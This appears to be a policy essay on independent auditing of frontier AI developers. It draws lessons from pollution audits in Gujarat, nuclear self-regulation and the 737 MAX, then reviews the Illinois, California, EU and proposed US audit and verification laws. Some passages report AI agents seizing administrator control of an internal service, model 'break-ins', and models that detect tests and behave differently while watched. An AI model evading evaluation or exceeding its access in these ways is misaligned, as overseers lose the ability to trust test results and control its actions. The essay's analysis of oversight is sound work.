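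The researchers tentatively estimate that the reforms cost $1,300 per plant and had benefits of $7,300. They also warn that the effects might fade after two years, for instance if the people doing the repeat checks began to collude with the auditors. The trial compared two kinds of outside audit, so it does not show that either is better than letting plants report their own pollution. But it is directly relevant to the Accord, which leaves the companies in the same position as the ordinary plants in Gujarat.

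### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration has to certify a new airliner before airlines can fly passengers in it. For decades it has let manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking on its behalf. In 2019 the agency's acting head told Congress that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more staff and another $1.8 billion. The practice had also coincided with a very safe period in American air travel.

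Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with MCAS, a program that could automatically push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing made the program much more powerful during development. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. In October 2019, an international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing had made it safe.

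Boeing had a commercial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA were also under pressure. The House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, cites a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure.

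A regulator can also wait too long when it has legal authority and a clear warning. After the first crash of Boeing's 737 MAX, the FAA's own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the plane could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency had the power to ground the plane, but it let airlines keep flying it while Boeing worked on new software. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees whom a manufacturer picks to act on the agency's behalf.

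### Why the results differed

| Checker | Who appoints and pays it | What it can see | What it can compel | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care members | Each company checked itself | Its own records | Expulsion, which the association had not used | No sign of faster improvement |
| Nuclear operators' institute | The operators jointly | Whole plants | Peer pressure, insurance costs and referral to the NRC | Probably safer plants |
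| Ordinary auditors in Gujarat | The plant | Whatever they bothered to measure | Little, because the regulator distrusted their reports | 29% of readings falsely passed |
| Reformed auditors in Gujarat | Researchers assigned them and paid from a central pool | The same plants, with repeat checks | Heavy penalties for extreme pollution, through the regulator | About 80% fewer false passes, and less pollution at the worst plants |
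| FAA on the 737 MAX | The government, though Boeing paid many of the people doing the checks | Largely what Boeing showed it | Refusal of a certificate, grounding | Two crashes |

The nuclear institute is evidence that an inspector can take industry money and still do its job. All the operators fund it together, and no single plant can replace it with a more lenient inspector. An operator also loses money and public support if a competitor has an accident, so it has a reason to want strict inspections everywhere. Chemical companies shared a reputation too, but that alone did not make the worst of them improve. The nuclear institute had fewer companies to deal with, and an uncooperative one could face action by the NRC.

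Both failures of outside checking began with the source of the information. Gujarat's regulator and the FAA were public bodies with serious powers, but both got their information from people paid by the company being inspected. Gujarat's regulator knew its reports were bad and mostly ignored them. The FAA trusted what it received, which was more dangerous.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

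Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, and one disaster could turn the public against all of them. That should make peer pressure easier to organise than it was among the chemical companies. But government regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, so an operator lost little by lending its best engineers to inspect another plant. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Google would see valuable trade secrets, and competition law could also hinder such inspections.

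Unlike reactor owners, AI developers don't share the cost of each other's accidents. A law could require every frontier developer to pay for part of the damage after a catastrophe at any one of them. Anthropic would then have a financial reason to care about OpenAI's testing, if the payments were large enough to matter to companies of that size. The Accord also has no regulator like the NRC behind it. Without one, an AI version of the nuclear institute might turn out more like Responsible Care.

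The comparison with Gujarat is weakest on measurement. Two engineers with the same equipment can measure the particles in a chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. Most AI dangers have no agreed limit, and two auditors who use the same flawed test will get the same wrong result. If their pay depended on agreement, as it did in Gujarat, they would also have a reason to avoid new tests that might produce unexpected results. Repeat checks would work better for narrower facts, such as whether a developer ran the tests it said it ran. Those checks could also be cheap, since an auditor can rerun an automated test on an exact copy of a model, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day.

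Plants in Gujarat knew when their auditor was coming, so they could run their filters that day and switch them off later. AI testing has a similar problem, because some models detect tests and behave differently during them. An unannounced visit catches a plant that cleans up for the auditor, but surprise does not help much if a model can distinguish a test from ordinary use by the task itself.

Qualified auditors are scarcer in AI than they were in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms were active in the first year of the trial and more wanted to take part than the researchers needed. Only a few organisations can examine a frontier model in depth, so random assignment would often mean choosing among two or three auditors, and removing a bad one would eliminate much of the supply. A public body could still choose the auditor and pay a fixed fee from a levy on developers. Duflo and colleagues suggest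 longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which would suit AI better than a new auditor each year.

The FAA's understanding of MCAS fell behind as Boeing altered the system over years of work on one aircraft. AI auditors could fall behind faster, because developers release new models every few months and use them internally before that. A one-time audit may soon be out of date. Continuing access, such as METR has at Anthropic, addresses this problem better than a certificate before release, but it also brings the auditor closer to the company, and the auditor may start to adopt the company's views.

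Brundage and colleagues use financial auditing as one of their main models for auditing AI. The comparison is useful partly because finance has had decades to deal with its conflicts of interest and has not removed the main one. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress created a board that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them, but the companies still choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no market where the audited party did not hire its auditor directly.

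Research on credit ratings also suggests that who pays for an assessment affects its result. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Large, well-known auditors should be more careful because they have a reputation to protect, but Duflo and colleagues note that even very concentrated American markets did not keep reporting reliable without regulation. AI auditing is likely to be concentrated too, because few people can do it.

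Financial auditors also have ledgers, bank statements and long-settled accounting rules. AI auditors have less to work with, and there is no long record of accidents to help distinguish an auditor's skill from luck. King and Lenox found that Responsible Care's members were not improving faster than other firms, but they could measure this only because American law made factories publish their emissions. They thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. It would currently be impossible in AI, where even a developer can overlook break-ins by its own models. If developers had to report such incidents in a standard form, researchers could begin to compare developers that have strict auditors with those that don't.

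## Laws and bills that would require outside checks

Illinois has passed the first American law that requires frontier developers to hire an outside auditor. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to test general-purpose AI models itself and fine their makers. Members of Congress have proposed stronger checks, but none had become law by the end of November 2026.

| Law or proposal | Who appoints and pays the checker | What the checker can see | What anyone can compel | Publication | Penalty |
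|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | The developer | Evidence of compliance with the developer's own framework | Nothing by the auditor; the state attorney general can sue | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (enacted) | Nobody yet; the state will register auditors | Left to later standards | No audit required | None | None for going without an audit |
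| EU AI Act (enacted) | The Commission, which can appoint experts | Documents and the model, including source code | Repairs, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Trade secrets stay confidential | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | The developer, from a list of licensed verifiers | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Suspension of a model by the Secretary of Commerce | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order |
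| American AI Security Act (proposed) | The government | The model, its training, safety tests and release plans | Changes before release, in most cases | Unclear | Unclear |
| National AI Charter Act (outline only) | A federal authority, funded by charter fees | Models in government test facilities and systems in use | Refusal of release, emergency shutdown | Unclear | Civil penalties |

### Illinois

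Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. DLA Piper (2026) describes the act as very similar to California's and New York's frontier AI laws, except that it requires an audit. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the audit requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. It takes effect on 1 January 2028, a year after most of the act.

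The developer chooses and pays the auditor. A brief by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, says the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer. An auditor therefore can't own shares in its client, but it can still want to be hired again the next year, as the factories' auditors did in Gujarat. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report, which also go to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

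The auditor checks whether the developer complied with its own safety framework. Such an audit would have caught the late tests that Anthropic disclosed in October 2024, but not the withdrawal of its pledge to pause, because a company that rewrites its framework and follows the new version is in compliance. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) does require the framework to cover the risks of models that a developer uses only internally, and the break-ins of 2026 began with internal tests.

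The reporting rules start earlier, in January 2027. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

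The fines are tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes to about $184 million a day, so the company takes in $3 million, the maximum fine, in less than half an hour. In the example of the two firms, the audit raises p, the chance of detection, but F, the penalty, stays close to zero unless publicity or lost customers add to it. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so people harmed by a violation can't sue under it.

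### California and Virginia

California started with two laws about AI auditors, neither of which requires developers to hire one. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that under SB 813, a state agency is to convene working groups on standards for independent verification organisations, the lawmakers' term for private bodies that check AI developers. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.

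Virginia is the third state with a law on the subject, but its law, HB 797, only orders a legislative commission to study how the state might license verifiers. The coalition, which advised lawmakers in Illinois and California, expects a licensing bill in early 2027.

Illinois has therefore created demand for auditors but has no system for licensing them. California has begun to build such a system, although it has not created the demand. The two states' measures could complement each other, since several of the developers that Illinois covers are headquartered in California.

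### The European Commission

The EU AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission more power than any American state has. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents don't settle whether it has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk. A systemic risk is roughly a danger large enough to affect the whole EU. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents without undue delay.

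The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue could be fined up to about $2 billion, which is enough to affect a decision about a release.

But the Commission does not have to examine every model, and developers don't need its approval before release. Its powers will matter only if it has the staff to use them. The European think tank interface has urged the EU and its member states to expand government testing and to support a private assessment market with grants and competitions.

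### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into three tiers, each of which adds duties to the one below:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.
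- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check compliance, much as in Illinois.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also keep a licensed verifier at work continuously.

The verifier has a harder job than an Illinois auditor because it must judge whether the framework itself is adequate. The bill defines an adequate framework as one that keeps risk low enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report simultaneously to the developer and a new Under Secretary of Commerce, so the developer cannot soften it first.

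The developer still chooses and pays the verifier, but the Under Secretary licenses it and must first find that it is independent of the AI industry. A verifier loses its licence if a model it has verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the weakness and the developer had ignored its advice. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report weaknesses. However, the bill also makes them immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Few small non-profits could insure themselves against such claims, so without immunity there might be no verifiers. But immunity leaves the threat of losing a licence as their main reason to be careful.

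The bill allows fines of up to $1 million a day for developers that refuse access or fail to file a report. After each report, a developer must describe what it has done or intends to do about the verifier's recommendations, but the bill sets no fine for deciding to do nothing. The Under Secretary's later rules might close this gap, because they must cover when corrective action is needed.

Incident reports might have made a difference in July. The bill counts "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident, which a developer must report to Commerce within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred. On 5 July OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", but if this was one, OpenAI would have had to report it by 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. That would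 have left an agency very little time to react, but OpenAI's senior managers, who apparently hadn't grasped what their staff had found, would at least have had to learn of it.

On 15 September OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed the bill's provision for independent audits. The company had never before backed a federal requirement of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI supported only parts of the bill, which at that time would also have protected it from stricter state laws. The endorsement shows that a leading developer thinks it can accept licensed verifiers, but leaves unclear whether OpenAI wanted the audit provision or the protection from state laws more.

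### Approval before release

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to certain models before releasing or substantially changing them. The NSA would have 30 days, and possibly another 30, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the release could go ahead.

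An earlier bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, also from opposite parties, would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful models before they go on sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

The National AI Charter Act, proposed by Democratic Representative Pramila Jayapal, goes furthest, but it is an outline released on 1 October, not an introduced bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that every AI company would need a charter, renewed every ten years. Congress would decide on charters for companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would decide on the rest. High-risk systems would have to be proven safe in isolated government facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order an emergency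 shutdown.

In theory, Jayapal's plan answers the three questions best, because the government would appoint the testers, see the system and be able to refuse its release. It would also be the easiest to abuse. If Congress had to vote on whether each large developer may exist, a company's charter could depend as much on its politics as on its safety record. The outline doesn't define "AI company", so it is unclear how many businesses would need a charter.

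### A failed threshold one week before release

Suppose one of the largest developers plans to release a model in a week, and an outside examiner finds today that the model exceeds the developer's own threshold for help with cyberattacks.

If the FRONTIER Act were in force, the examiner would be the developer's licensed verifier. When a finding overturned an earlier favourable report, the verifier would have seven days to send a supplement to the developer and the Under Secretary. The developer would then have 21 days to give the Under Secretary its response and the verifier's opinion of that response, so the government could receive the supplement on the day of the release and the developer's response three weeks later. State attorneys general who had signed up would also get the supplement, but the bill's publication rule covers only the regular reports, so the public might not learn of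 it.

Two routes are faster. The bill requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so if the framework forbids the release, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general could ask a court to block it. However, the developer could raise the framework's threshold on Wednesday, release the model the following Monday and publish its reasons up to 30 days after the change. The Commerce Department's minimum standards for frameworks would be the only obstacle.

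The Secretary of Commerce can also issue an emergency order. If a verifier decides that a failure poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary can then suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a new finding. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger leaves no time.

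The bill before the House of Representatives defines an "imminent" catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending," and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of great harm. A model that could help attackers next year might therefore qualify today, even if no disaster is close. A developer would dispute that reading, and the Secretary, whom the president can dismiss, would have to be willing to defend it.

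Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would already have the model. If the developer had timed its release for the end of the 30 days, the review would be in its fourth week. If the NSA found the problem itself, it could recommend a fix, and the developer would generally have to make that fix before release, without anyone having to prove an emergency. The NSA could probably also use the extra 30 days.

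The outcome is less certain if a private auditor finds the problem. The developer has to give the NSA information about its safety tests, but it might argue that this requirement doesn't include a result that arrives in the last week. The bill also covers only certain dangers, so the NSA might have no reason to object if the model had instead failed a threshold for escaping human control.

The main difference is what happens if the government does nothing. The release goes ahead under the FRONTIER Act unless an official steps in, while under the American AI Security Act it waits until the NSA's deadline passes. The Illinois audit would probably make no difference that week, because it happens once a year and the auditor can't stop a release.

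### Prospects after the elections

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November, according to Lau and colleagues. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of respondents called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The firm still considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain, because a Republican remains president. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have. If President Trump vetoed a bill, Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override the veto.

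If the FRONTIER Act and the American AI Security Act don't pass before this Congress ends in early January, they will expire and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte still hoped in September for a November hearing and a December floor vote.

The partnership behind the FRONTIER Act came under strain over state laws. The July version would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, defended this as a way to avoid a patchwork of rules. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, had already complained in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that an earlier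 draft turned the states' floor into "a federal ceiling".

Carson has a good point about future laws, because no state could respond to the next failure with a stricter audit requirement. Illinois itself would lose less than his phrase suggests, since the FRONTIER Act contains a similar annual audit.

On 19 November Trahan released a revised summary of the bill, which would now preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would also widen incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. By the end of the month, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and the full text was not public. A bill without him might pass the House more easily in January but would face more difficulty in the Senate. OpenAI's response to the redraft will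 help show its motives, because a company that mainly wanted independent audits should still support a bill that no longer shields it from stricter state laws.

### Who controls the overseer?

The fourth premise of the case for oversight is that an outside body would do better than the companies. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

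Outside checks can end up protecting the companies through regulatory capture. Overseers need experts, and most people who can evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them, as Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry. Verifiers will therefore hire from the companies they check and lose staff to them, and developers will know more than anyone else about the rules legislators are writing.

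This is a serious objection to a poorly designed overseer, but a weak defence of self-regulation, under which companies control the checker completely. Legislators can also reduce the danger through measures like the FRONTIER Act's licences and its requirement that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, report every year on whether verifiers are independent. The bill's worst feature for independence is that developers choose and pay their verifiers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators, which would be much closer to the arrangement that worked in Gujarat.

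Rules can also protect large companies by burdening their rivals, a risk that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned about, according to the law firm Baker Botts. A CDT paper also warns of "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, compares the risk to a city where only three firms are allowed to inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months, a shortage that would keep new builders out as effectively as a ban.

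The bills' size thresholds address most of this objection. A start-up with little revenue does not need an audit in Illinois or under the FRONTIER Act, and only companies with billions in revenue need a permanent verifier. The objection is stronger against Jayapal's charters, which every AI company would need. It also applies to a company growing quickly past the FRONTIER Act's top threshold, because the company would have only 90 days to find a verifier once the system is running.

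Exempting small companies risks leaving dangerous models unregulated. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) explains that a legal definition can be too narrow to cover dangerous models or so broad that it burdens harmless ones. The FRONTIER Act allows officials to raise its thresholds but not to lower them. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall outside the law, and only Congress could extend it to cover them.

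### Scarce auditors, weak tests and secrets

Qualified auditors are scarce, partly because of funding. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian: "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) found that the wider field of checking AI systems was fragmented and largely ad hoc, and examined whether to professionalize it.

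The usual reply to concerns about a shortage of auditors is that a legal duty will give them a reason to train staff. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay until 2028 gives them about a year and a half to prepare. The FRONTIER Act goes further by starting its verification duty a year after Commerce licenses the first verifier able to take a client. This avoids requiring developers to hire verifiers before any are available, but an administration hostile to the law could prevent the duty from ever beginning by licensing nobody. A fixed date, with government testers as a fallback, would be safer.

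More auditors would not make the tests more reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very difficult to ensure that results hold outside the settings evaluators tried. "It's a mess," said Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford. She said the problem grows when evaluators test many agents working together instead of one model.

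Weak tests undermine the companies' assurances as much as an auditor's, since both use much the same methods. Weak tests matter less for factual questions, such as whether a developer ignored an alert or changed a threshold shortly before a release. Premise four is therefore fairly strong for facts that managers may overlook or prefer not to report, but much weaker for predictions about how a model will behave.

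Legislators face a dilemma because what auditors can check differs from what the public wants to know. The Illinois measure has auditors check whether a company followed its own rules, which they can determine, but compliance may mean little. The FRONTIER Act would have verifiers judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, which nobody can measure well. A verifier's approval could then persuade people that a model is safer than the evidence shows. The bill would require verifiers to describe their methods and the limits on what they could examine, but a busy reader will probably remember only whether the model passed.

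Developers worry that outside auditors will leak trade secrets or methods of attack, while the public worries that companies will delete whatever embarrasses them. The FRONTIER Act lets companies restrict note-taking during compliance audits and require auditors to read documents on site. Companies can also redact public reports, but they must describe and justify each kind of redaction, and officials can read a verifier's full report. This compromise is sensible if officials have the time and the will to read the full reports.

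Auditors may find it harder to get information from employees than from documents. Two of the three safety staff OpenAI dismissed in the autumn told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive company information, and it disputed that staff should be afraid to work with outsiders. The bill would give auditors and verifiers a right of access to staff, but its sponsors' summary mentions no protection from retaliation for employees who talk to them.

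### Catastrophes and everyday harm

The bills mostly concern disasters. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A program like COMPAS that misjudged thousands of defendants would not count, however much harm it did in total. The CDT paper warns that the industry's own proposals have the same emphasis and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties.

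Supporters can reply that one law doesn't have to do everything. Judging the risk of biological weapons and checking a hiring program for bias take different skills, and a single auditor responsible for both might do neither well. Broadband Breakfast reports in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that the FRONTIER Act would leave states free to protect minors and regulate how businesses use AI, and that generally applicable laws would stay in force.

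That reply works only if somebody passes and enforces the other laws, and the record so far is discouraging. In 2021 New York City required audits of AI hiring tools, but CDT says the law appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its broad AI law with one based mainly on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which campaigns for civil liberties, said the change removed many important safety and testing requirements.
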